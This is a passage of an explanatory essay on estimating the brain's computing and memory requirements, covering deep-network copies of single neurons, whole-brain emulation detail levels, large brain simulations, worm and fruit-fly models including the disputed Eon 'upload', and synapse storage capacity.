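Beniaguev and his colleagues mainly tried to reproduce the behavior of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, which Etay Hay and colleagues had published in 2011. The model divides the dendrites into many compartments, with a dozen kinds of ion channel, and running it requires solving thousands of equations at every step. Beniaguev's team sent random trains of spikes to synapses all over the dendrites and recorded the model's voltage and output spikes. They then trained networks to predict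 both, millisecond by millisecond, from the input spikes alone.

Ordinary fully connected networks failed in every arrangement the researchers tried, but a temporal convolutional network succeeded. This type of network applies the same weights at every moment to a sliding window of the recent past, which suits inputs whose order and timing matter. The successful network had 7 layers with 128 channels each, where a channel is one pattern detector that slides along the input. It explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage and predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.991. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

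An AUC of 0.991 is less impressive than it looks, because the cell fired in only about one millisecond out of a thousand. To turn scores into predicted spikes, the researchers chose a cut-off that gave false alarms in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two per second for a cell that fires about once per second. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that some of these false alarms are real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, but the copy still falls short of functional equivalence.

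Most of the depth came from the NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the NMDA current and left only a faster, simpler kind of excitation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well, with an AUC of 0.991 and 95.0% of the variance explained. A single branch with nine NMDA synapses needed only four hidden units. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, the version published in *Neuron* in 2021, gives the depth needed for the full cell as five to eight layers.

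### From one cell to 1e21 FLOP/s

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues count about 10 million parameters in the network (*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, 2023). Simulating one millisecond uses each parameter about once, in a multiplication and an addition, so it takes 2e7 FLOPs. At a thousand steps per second, one neuron requires 2e10 FLOP/s, and 86 billion neurons require 1.7e21 FLOP/s. This total is the source of the round figure of 1e21, and it is more than ten thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range.

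This calculation assumes that every neuron in the brain needs as much computation as one of the largest and most elaborate kinds. Only 16 billion of the 86 billion are in the cortex, and they would account for 3e20. Most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only a handful of inputs each. The calculation also counts arithmetic on inputs that are zero. Even at the highest input rates in the study, no more than about 16 spikes arrived per millisecond, so nearly all of the network's 1,278 input channels carried a zero at any moment. A program that acted only on spikes could skip most of the arithmetic in the first layer, but not in the later layers.

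More importantly, nobody had shown that a smaller network wouldn't work. Beniaguev and colleagues called the network's size an upper bound because they had tried only two types of network, and training can fail to find a smaller one that would work. They released their data so that others could look for one.

### Smaller copies of the same cell

Spieler and colleagues designed a network to resemble a neuron, called the "expressive leaky memory" (ELM) neuron. Each arriving spike leaves a trace that fades, and the cell's state is a set of memory units that each fade at their own rate. At every step, a small network with one hidden layer uses the traces and the memories to update the memories. A weighted sum of the memories gives the chance of a spike. A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch would. Because the memories retain information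 about past inputs, the model doesn't have to reprocess a long window of them.

They trained it on the same data and aimed for the same spike-prediction score of 0.991. The last column below is a rough estimate of compute, assuming two FLOPs per parameter per millisecond.

| Copy of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | about 10 million | 1.7e21 |
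| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 4.6e19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 9e18 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,000 | 1.4e18 |

The implied computing power fell by a factor of more than 1,000 while the cell and the accuracy stayed the same, so most of the 1e21 figure came from the choice of network. A search for even smaller networks that reproduce the cell's behavior might lower the figure again.

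Yet even the smallest entry is 14 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and counting only the cortex lowers it to about 2.6e17, which is still above the range. Spieler and colleagues also found that accurate prediction required 10 to 20 memory units, whereas Izhikevich's model has two variables. Removing the hidden layer made the predictions significantly worse. A point neuron is too simple for a brain model that must copy cells like this one to the millisecond.

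Cruder models do well when the standard is lower. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of a detailed model of a layer 2/3 cell receiving inputs like those in a living brain. A simpler model that added the inputs linearly and applied a single curve to the total was over 90% accurate. But the test covered only voltages below the firing threshold, so it left out the spikes that the cell sends to other neurons.

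All these studies copy a computer model of a cell. The real cell could be harder to replace, because the model leaves things out, including learning, but could also be easier, because real synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter. The brain therefore has to work with cells that don't always respond the same way to the same input, and a copy accurate to the millisecond may spend much of its computation on detail that the rest of the brain doesn't use. The copies do show that the computation used by a detailed simulation is a poor measure of the computation needed to reproduce the cell's input-output behaviour. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* trained a different network on a layer 5 cell and projected that, for 5,000 cells, it would run five orders of magnitude faster than the usual equations.

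How accurate each copy of a neuron has to be depends on the network around it, and researchers have barely begun to test this. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) builds networks of ELM neurons, for example with 1,024 in the main layer, to study the tradeoffs of making the neurons more elaborate.

### Human neurons

The layer 5 cell came from a rat, and human cells have larger dendritic trees. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, compared the two species by turning Beniaguev's method round. Instead of looking for a network large enough to copy each cell, they kept a three-layer network fixed and measured how badly it did. They built models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, adjusted the inputs so that every cell fired about once per second, and converted the AUC into a complexity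 index:

*Index = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2*

The index is logarithmic, with an AUC of 0.999 giving 0 and an AUC of 0.9 giving 1. Human cells averaged 0.38 and rat cells 0.22. These correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network's error was about twice as large for human cells. Total dendritic area explained 74% of the variation in the index. The rest of the gap between species came mostly from the synapses, because human NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage and pass more current in the data Aizenbud and colleagues used. When they gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells were still more complex, but by a smaller margin.

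Twice the error doesn't suggest that human neurons need hundreds of times more computation. The three-layer network copied the average human cell better than the seven-layer network had copied the rat's layer 5 cell. But the targets weren't equally difficult, because the 24 human models had voltage-driven sodium and potassium channels only in the cell body and axon, and so couldn't produce calcium spikes like those Gidon et al. had recorded in human dendrites. Well-tested models with voltage-driven channels in the dendrites are rare, and the smallest adequate model of a human neuron will remain unknown until there are more of them.

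The study, published in *PNAS* in 2026, compared isolated cells and didn't test whether a network of the more complex ones is more intelligent. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, however, suggests in its title that the secret may lie in the power of a single cell.

### Neuromodulators, glia and gap junctions

Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals to add little computation, for reasons such as their slowness and imprecise targeting. These reasons apply to some of the signals better than to others.

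Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons respond, often for seconds or longer. They can make the same wiring produce different rhythms in the circuit of about 30 neurons that drives a crab's stomach. But tracking them could take little computation. A program could divide the brain into about 1.2 billion cubes, each a tenth of a millimetre across, and track 100 chemicals in each. Updating every chemical ten times per second, at 10 FLOPs an update, would take 1.2e13 FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

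Simulating the effects on the receiving cells could take more computation. If a chemical altered every synapse differently, and the program recalculated each one once per second, that chemical alone would require 1e14 to 1e15 updates per second, at least as many as the spikes themselves. A slow signal takes little computation only if its effects are also uniform enough for a program to handle many synapses with a few shared numbers.

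Glia can also take part in decisions. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming didn't move them forward. Calcium built up in certain glial cells as the attempts failed, and these cells then made the fish stop trying. A running total of failed attempts that fades over several seconds would reproduce this effect. Updating a model the size of Izhikevich's ten times per second for each of the brain's 84 billion non-neuronal cells would take only 1.1e13 FLOP/s. The estimate would rise steeply if the fine extensions that glia wrap around synapses each acted independently, because a program would then have to model each one separately.

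Gap junctions are direct electrical contacts through which current flows from one neuron into another. They are fast and connect particular cells, so two of Carlsmith's reasons don't apply. Each also takes more computation to simulate than an ordinary synapse, because the current depends on the difference between two constantly changing voltages and a program has to keep recalculating it, not just when a spike arrives. At 3 FLOPs per millisecond, a gap junction takes 3,000 FLOP/s, compared with 0.1 to 100 for an ordinary synapse on Carlsmith's figures.

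Gap junctions are comparatively rare, which limits how much they add to the estimate. In the adult cortex they mostly join inhibitory neurons, which are a minority. If a tenth of the brain's neurons had 100 gap junctions each, there would be about 4e11 junctions, and simulating them would take 1.3e15 FLOP/s. That would more than double Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s but add only about 1% to his upper figure of 1e17.

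His conclusion therefore holds for rare contacts and for slow signals with broad effects, but whether the slow signals' effects are that broad is an open question. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the functional importance of gap junctions, glia and neuromodulators as poorly understood, and note that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation. Those models therefore can't be used to determine how much detail a simulation of neuromodulation needs.

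### Why recordings haven't settled the question

A direct test of what a neuron computes would be to record all its inputs and its output in a behaving animal, then look for the smallest model that predicts the output from the inputs. Nobody can do this for a cell with thousands of synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method yet records single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They recommend experiments that disturb chosen neurons and measure what changes, because passive recordings are often compatible with several different settings of a model's parameters.

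Complete recordings might not be enough either. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, two of the experts Carlsmith consulted, tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the roughly 3,500 transistors of the MOS 6502, the chip in Carlsmith's *Donkey Kong* example, while it ran three video games. They had a perfect wiring diagram and could read the state of every transistor at every moment. They then analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse brains, by removing transistors one at a time, comparing each one's activity with the brightness of the screen, and searching for patterns across the whole chip.

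The methods produced many results but little understanding. They didn't show how transistors form logic gates or how the gates form the parts that carry out instructions, which is what an engineer would want to know. Removing certain transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* but neither of the other games. Those transistors carry out simple steps that only that game happened to depend on, so it would be misleading to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors, as a neuroscientist might.

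An estimate of computing power depends on this kind of knowledge. The chip runs at about a million cycles per second, so updating 3,500 transistors each cycle takes 3.5e9 updates per second. An instruction takes at least two cycles, so a programmer who knows the instruction set can reproduce the games by imitating at most 500,000 instructions per second, a number 7,000 times smaller. Someone with only the recordings wouldn't know about this shortcut.

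The same methods might mislead less when applied to brains than to chips, because brains tolerate the loss of single cells and their neurons vary far more than transistors do. But Jonas and Kording could see where the methods went wrong because engineers already knew how the chip worked, whereas neuroscientists have no known account of how the brain works to check their results against.

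## Computer simulations of whole brains and large parts of them

Nobody knows how closely a model must copy each neuron, so people who simulate whole brains have to pick a level of detail and see how the model behaves. Simulations so far give a fair idea of how much hardware each level needs, but much less evidence about which level is enough.

### Levels of detail, from populations to molecules

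Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, listed eleven levels of detail at which a computer might copy a human brain. At the coarsest, a program represents the brain's functions as a few hundred modules. At the finest, it follows quantum interactions between molecules. For eight of the levels they estimated the computing power needed to keep up with a living brain, by multiplying three numbers:

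*FLOP/s = things to update × FLOPs per update × updates per second*

| Level of detail | Things to update | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged populations of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1 | 100 | 1e15 | 50 |
| Spiking neurons | 1e15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each part of a cell | 1e15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e22 | 10,000 |
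| Metabolism | 1e18 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e25 | 1e6 |
| Proteins | 1e19 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e26 | 1e7 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e20 states | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e27 | 1e8 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 1e21 states | 1,000 | 1e6 | 1e30 | 1e9 |
| Single molecules | 1e25 molecules | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 | 3e14 |

The figure of 1e18 for spiking neurons doesn't match its formula, which multiplies 1e15 connections by 10 FLOPs and 1,000 steps to give 1e19. The next row's total of 1e22 looks ten times too high. Sandberg and Bostrom describe its 1,000 FLOPs as the computation needed to simulate one compartment for one millisecond, but then multiply by 10,000 steps per second instead of 1,000. Using 1,000 steps gives 1e21. With both corrections, modelling the electrical state of every part of a cell takes 100 times as much computing power as modelling simple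 spiking neurons, compared with 10,000 times in the printed figures.

Even the printed figure for spiking neurons is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, mainly because it is calculated from time-steps instead of spikes. Counting spikes at Carlsmith's firing rates would give 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s.

The choice of row matters far more than these slips, and it depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom, because the small, fast events affect the large, slow ones only in aggregate. In turbulent water, by contrast, nobody can predict the large swirls without computing the small ones too. A brain model works at a given level only if a summary can replace everything below that level. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this might be possible at the synapse, with a simple rule in place of its chemistry.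 They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances in a brain do sometimes grow. If disturbances grew from every level, an emulation would have to copy everything.

Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled a small group of experts at a workshop they held in Oxford in 2007. Most expected the level of detail needed to be somewhere from spiking neurons to metabolism, which the table puts at 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might have to include protein complexes. Nobody had evidence that could settle the question.

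Their forecasts also varied widely. They predicted that a million dollars would buy enough computing power to simulate spiking neurons by 2019 if supercomputers kept improving at the same rate, or by 2042 if computing power followed the slower trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 date was too early. In 2020, a million dollars bought a hundred V100 GPUs at $10,000 each, which together provided about 1e16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of even the printed requirement.

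They left out the simulated body and surroundings as too small to matter. For realistic vision alone they quote an estimate of 5e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s. That is tiny compared with 1e18, but it is about as much as Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the whole brain. (A cruder world, like a video game's, would do for testing.)

### The largest runs

The first four runs in this table come from a survey of large simulations in the same 2008 report.

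| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Model of the neuron | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 1e11 | 1e15 | Izhikevich's model | 27 processors |
| Blue Brain, 2006 | 10,000 | 1e8 | Many compartments | 8,192 processors |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues, 2006 | 22 million | 1.1e10 | Six compartments | IBM Blue Gene |
| IBM, 2007 | 8 million | 5e10 | Similar to Izhikevich's | 4,096 processors |
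| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9e12 | Similar to Izhikevich's | 147,456 processors |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 4.8e13 | Point neuron | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | About 10 million | 2.6e10 | Many compartments | Fugaku |
| Jülich test | 20 billion | 1e14 | Spiking neuron | JUPITER |

In 2005, Izhikevich simulated a model the size of a human brain on a computer cluster that would fit in a small room. The cluster took 4.2 million seconds, or about seven weeks, to simulate one second. It had far too little memory to store 1e15 synapses, so the program generated random connections as it ran and didn't save them.

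His run also gives a rough check on the estimates. Twenty-seven processors running at 3 billion cycles per second for 4.2 million seconds complete 3.4e17 cycles. A processor of that time did at most a few FLOPs per cycle, so simulating one second of activity in a brain-sized network of simple spiking neurons took at most about 1e18 FLOPs, including regenerating the connections. That is well below the 1e19 that Sandberg and Bostrom's formula gives.

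Djurfeldt's run allows a similar check for more detailed neurons. The machine ran at 1.15e13 FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, so it used 6.8e16 FLOPs per simulated second. Scaled from 22 million neurons to 1e11, that would be 3e20, which is closer to the corrected figure of 1e21 than to the printed 1e22.

The Blue Brain project favored detail over size. According to Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, it began in 2005 with the aim of building a digital rodent brain, and related goals later became part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013. Blue Brain's 2006 run used twice as many processors as IBM's 2007 run to simulate about a thousandth as many neurons. IBM's 2009 simulation had more neurons than a cat's cortex and ran hundreds of times slower than real time. When IBM announced it, Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, publicly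 dismissed it because it used point neurons.

The Fudan group, led by Jianfeng Feng, used brain scans to decide how strongly to connect the regions of its model. The model had as many neurons as a human brain but only 4.8e13 synapses, or about 560 per neuron, which is half the lowest estimate for a real brain. The Allen Institute and Japanese researchers used Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex, which has far fewer neurons, and divided each neuron into many compartments. Fugaku can supply about 4e10 FLOP/s per simulated neuron, at least 10,000 times what Zanichelli and colleagues allow for a mouse neuron in a simpler model.

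The Jülich research centre in Germany hasn't yet reported a full simulation on its supercomputer JUPITER. According to Futurism, its team showed that a spiking network could be scaled up to roughly the size of the human cortex and run on the machine, but hadn't yet done the simulation they wanted to do at that size. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes a different project, in which Jülich researchers used 4,096 of JUPITER's chips to train CytoNet, an AI model that maps the structure of brain tissue, on images from 21 post-mortem brains. CytoNet doesn't simulate neural activity.

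### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected speed to be a harder problem than storage. Zanichelli and colleagues now think that memory and the links between processors limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than speed does.

They estimate that a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on whether it is modeled as a point or as five compartments. The mouse row below is calculated from these figures. The other rows apply them to other neuron counts, so they are rough. A fly's neurons have fewer synapses than a mouse's, so they would need less memory.

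| Brain | Neurons | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 9e7 to 1.2e9 | 5 to 9 megabytes |
| Fly | 140,000 | 4e10 to 6e11 | 2 to 4 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2e13 to 3e14 | 1 to 2 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 2.6e16 to 3.4e17 | 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes |

A laptop can simulate the worm's brain, and a single GPU can simulate the fly's. Simulating the human brain would require the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, at 288 gigabytes each. The arithmetic would require at most 3,400 of these GPUs, even if each performed only 1e14 FLOP/s. The group's website gives a higher estimate of the computing speed needed, which would bring the two GPU counts considerably closer.

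The size of IBM's two simulations closely followed the memory available. The 2007 machine had about 1 terabyte and held 5e10 synapses, or 21 bytes for each. The 2009 machine had 144 terabytes and held 8.9e12 synapses, or 16 bytes for each. Izhikevich avoided this limit by not storing his synapses, but a network that stores no synapses can't retain what it learns.

Reading the memory is also slow. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the program fetches the synapse's data, perhaps 8 bytes, and does only a few FLOPs with it. A V100 can read about 9e11 bytes per second from its own memory, enough for roughly 1e11 synapses per second. At one FLOP each, that uses a thousandth of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Ordinary AI programs avoid this problem by processing many inputs together, so they use each number fetched from memory many times. A simulation of one brain can't do this because it has only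 one stream of experience to process.

Spreading the model over more machines adds memory but also traffic between them. One neuron's spikes may have to reach thousands of others on hundreds of different machines. To run in real time with one-millisecond steps, a program has to compute a step and deliver its spikes a thousand times per second, and each step has to wait for its slowest message. The Fudan group needed a special two-stage routing scheme to handle this traffic. Zanichelli and colleagues give no figure for the links between machines, because it depends on the hardware and on an accurate wiring diagram, which does not yet exist for any mammal.

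### What a large run proves

A simulation's size shows that someone had enough hardware to simulate that many neurons at that level of detail. If point neurons with the right connections are enough for human-level performance, existing supercomputers are already close to being able to run enough of them, though perhaps not in real time.

Most of the problem is getting the connections right. Izhikevich's network had as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, but nobody supposed it could think, because its wiring was random. Doubling its size would not have made it more like a brain. Markus Diesmann, one of the Jülich researchers, told *New Scientist* that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". That is a good reason to build them, but it doesn't show that those things include human abilities.

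A simulation is best judged by what its builders compared it with. The Fudan model reproduced some of the slow changes in blood oxygen that brain scans record in a person at rest. Each point in such a scan averages over many neurons and several seconds, so very different patterns of spikes could produce the same image. A match at that scale is real evidence about how brain regions influence one another, but weak evidence that the individual simulated neurons behave realistically.

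### A worm with 300 neurons

If hardware were the main obstacle to simulating brains, the smallest nervous systems would be the first to be simulated successfully. *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing cells by hand on printed micrographs. The diagram showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Schons imagines a critic pointing out that forty years later there is "still no convincing digital worm".

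Existing simulations of the worm *C. elegans* are partial. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, has simulated a worm that crawls, but its neurons send signals to the body without receiving any back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also sends what the body senses back to the neurons. It has 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, and a body with 96 muscles, and it wriggles towards a simulated source of food in a realistic zigzag. A real worm also looks for its preferred temperature, learns which smells go with food, sleeps and, if male, searches for mates, and no model does all of this.

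According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the BAAIWorm team could check its model neurons against electrical recordings for only five cells, and had to group the rest with those five by function. The wiring diagram doesn't give the strengths of the synapses, so a program adjusted the strengths until the model's overall activity resembled recordings. Many different combinations of strengths could presumably produce a similar match.

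The wiring diagram may also be unsuitable for some purposes. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't go where the anatomy predicted, because many travelled outside the synapses. The worm uses over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift between cells, and some act within seconds. No simulation of the worm includes them. This is some evidence against Carlsmith's view that such signals add little, at least in worms. They may still take little computation to simulate, but a model that leaves them out gets the behaviour wrong.

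Another approach is to train an artificial network to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings, without modelling the biology. In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained networks on data from 284 worms and could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Doubling the amount of data cut the error by a factor of about 1.6. On that trend, they would need data from about 8,400 worms to predict two minutes ahead. More computing power would not have helped much, because they had no more recordings to train on.

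### Flies, and one that was said to be uploaded

Fruit flies have given better results. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a female's brain, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The model treats each neuron as a single point whose voltage leaks away between inputs. It includes no hormones or learning, and whether a cell excites or inhibits others depends on an algorithm's prediction of its neurotransmitter. Yet when Shiu's group activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, the neurons that drive feeding responded, and stimulating sensory neurons from the antennae activated the neurons for grooming. This is some of the best evidence that wiring and very simple neurons can reproduce much of what a brain does, at least for reflexes.

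Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used the wiring diagram differently, to model the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They fixed the connections of 64 cell types according to the diagram and trained the network's remaining parameters until it could do a visual task. The trained network predicted how real cells respond. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, such models are mostly right about whether a neuron responds more to light or dark spots, but their predictions don't always match real cells, and it is unclear how far they extend to other cell types.

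In March 2026 Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, put both models into a simulated body and released a video of the fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and eating. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and millions of people saw the posts. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which followed a few days later, is much more modest. (Shiu worked on the fly and is also one of the authors of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*.)

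The program repeats a 15-millisecond loop. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than a thousand of these. Two of the neurons it reads steer, another sets the forward speed and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into movements of the body's 87 joints. The movement changes what the body senses, and the loop begins again. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The visual model barely affects what the simulated fly does, and Eon describes its contribution as "decorative".

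So the brain model determines when the fly walks or grooms, and other software controls how. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that this hides the brain model's errors. Software that can already make the body walk will turn almost any signal into plausible steps, and in an arena with one thing to do at a time, even random commands might produce behavior that looks normal. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation and is developing its own tests for it, wants to see whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a fly's. It asks, for example, whether the digital fly has the internal compass that tracks a real fly's heading. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raises the same question, and asks how the brain could control the body without any model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

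Some of the company's own advisers objected too. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and another adviser, the economist Robin Hanson, reposted his comment. Both men had attended Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop in 2007, so they were not hostile to the idea of uploading.

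Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington tested the complaint in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a network based on the worm's wiring diagram to the body of a simulated fly, then trained an artificial network to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements, rewarding it for walking properly. The fly learned to walk, but a worm has no legs, so the skill must have come from the training and not from the worm's wiring. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* presented the study as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. One peer reviewer of *The digital sphinx* thought its main purpose was to refute Eon.

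The experiment shows that lifelike movement is not evidence of a lifelike brain, but it doesn't show that the brain model in Eon's fly does nothing. Eon's team read out neurons that earlier experiments had linked to turning, grooming and feeding, rather than training a network to find walking instructions in arbitrary neural activity. The path from the taste of sugar to those neurons runs through the fly's real wiring, and it had worked in Shiu's model before the model had a body. The video therefore adds little to the evidence for the brain model, and mainly shows that such a model can be connected to a body. Eon Systems says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough for the fly's full behaviour.

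### Why data is now the bottleneck

Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that modest computer clusters could already simulate the brains of ants and fruit flies, even with several compartments per neuron. But the fly models also needed a wiring diagram, which wasn't available for another sixteen years. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data is the main limit on models of every animal they looked at. They work in the field and want more money spent on collecting data, but the example of the worm supports their conclusion.

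*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the work into scanning a particular brain and turning the scan into something that runs. Scanning is getting cheaper. The cost of tracing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which took ten years to make. The biggest mouse map so far covers a cubic millimetre of cortex, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The biggest human map is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and only 104 of its neurons have been fully checked. Images of a whole human brain at 10-nanometre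 resolution would fill at least 2e21 bytes before compression, roughly a million times the memory needed to run the simple model in the table above.

Turning a scan into a working model is harder, because the electron microscopes that produce these maps show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. They don't show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels are in a membrane, and these determine how strong the synapse is and how easily the cell fires. Researchers would like to find out by recording a brain's activity and then mapping the same brain, but they have rarely done both. The most complete recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain or half of a worm's neurons. They usually last minutes or hours and are too slow to detect single spikes. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain.

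Recording brain activity will probably continue to lag behind mapping brain structure. A laboratory can take years to slice and photograph a dead brain, but a living one moves, and light doesn't travel far through it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to record and map the same individual worms, zebrafish and flies, learn from them how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does, and use that knowledge to fill in the gaps for larger brains.

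If this works, it would also improve the estimates of computing power. Researchers could remove the neuropeptides, compartments or gap junctions from a digital worm that behaves like a real one, and see which removals stop it behaving that way. That would be the first direct evidence of which level of detail in Sandberg and Bostrom's table is needed to reproduce an animal's behaviour. The findings might not apply to people, because few of the worm's neurons fire spikes.

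## Estimates of the brain's memory and communication capacity

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity range from about a hundred megabytes, based on tests of what people remember, to thousands of terabytes, based on measurements of synapses.

### How much one synapse can store

Engineers measure storage in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and eight bits make a byte. Anything with N distinguishable states can store log2 N bits, so an on-off switch stores one bit and a dial with 16 reliable settings stores four. The number of reliable settings is hard to determine for a synapse. A synapse can be almost any size, but small differences in size carry no information if the brain can't set the size precisely.

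Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment to measure this precision. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and sit on the same stretch of dendrite, so whatever rule adjusts synapses should adjust both alike. Any difference in their sizes shows how imprecise the adjustment is.

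The researchers used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. The block contained 449 synapses. They couldn't measure synaptic strength directly in dead tissue, so they measured the volume of each dendritic spine's head, which correlates closely with the strength of its synapse. Data from two more animals brought the total to 17 usable pairs.

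The largest heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest, but within a typical pair the standard deviation was only 8.3% of the mean. Synapses from one axon on different dendrites were no more alike than synapses picked at random. The researchers then calculated how many strengths would fit into the 60-fold range if each is blurred by 8.3%:

*N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × z)*

The value z sets how far apart neighbouring strengths must be. They chose a z of about 1, at which an ideal observer would assign a synapse to the right strength 69% of the time. This gives 26 strengths, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

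Bartol and colleagues call this a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines would make the pairs look less alike than they are. But the figure is too high in another respect, because an observer who is wrong 31% of the time can't recover all 4.7 bits. At 95% accuracy, the same formula gives about 15 strengths and 3.9 bits. Synapses also release neurotransmitter so unreliably that the stored value can't be read from a single spike. The researchers calculated that a synapse that responds to one spike in ten would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to reach the precision they saw. That takes 22 minutes at one spike per second.

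Later measurements have mostly given lower figures. In 2018 Cailey Bromer and colleagues applied the method to another part of the rat hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, and found 2.7 bits, or 3.7 after stimulation that strengthened the synapses. In 2024 Mohammad Samavat and colleagues reanalysed the original region with a different statistical method and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, a larger study of mouse visual cortex, raises a more serious doubt. The size of a synapse there was well described as the sum of two parts, one that takes only two values and one that varies continuously. When two synapses joined the same pair of cells, the two-valued parts tended to match and the continuous parts didn't, so the continuous part may be mostly random drift. If only the two-valued part records what the cells have learned, each of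 these synapses stores about one bit. The studies covered different brain regions, so both results could be right.

### Strengths and wiring

With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses at 4.7 bits each, the brain's synaptic strengths could store about 60 to 600 terabytes. At one bit each, they could store 13 to 125 terabytes. Sharma uses a higher figure of 1e15 bytes, or 1,000 terabytes, but he misreads Bartol's result as 4.7 states per synapse instead of 4.7 bits. With 4.7 states per synapse, the capacity would be at most 280 terabytes.

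None of these totals includes the wiring, meaning which neurons each synapse joins. A program could not use the strengths without it. Identifying one neuron out of 1e11 takes log2(1e11), or about 37 bits, nearly eight times as many as recording a synapse's strength. Identifying one neuron per synapse across the whole brain would take 460 to 4,600 terabytes.

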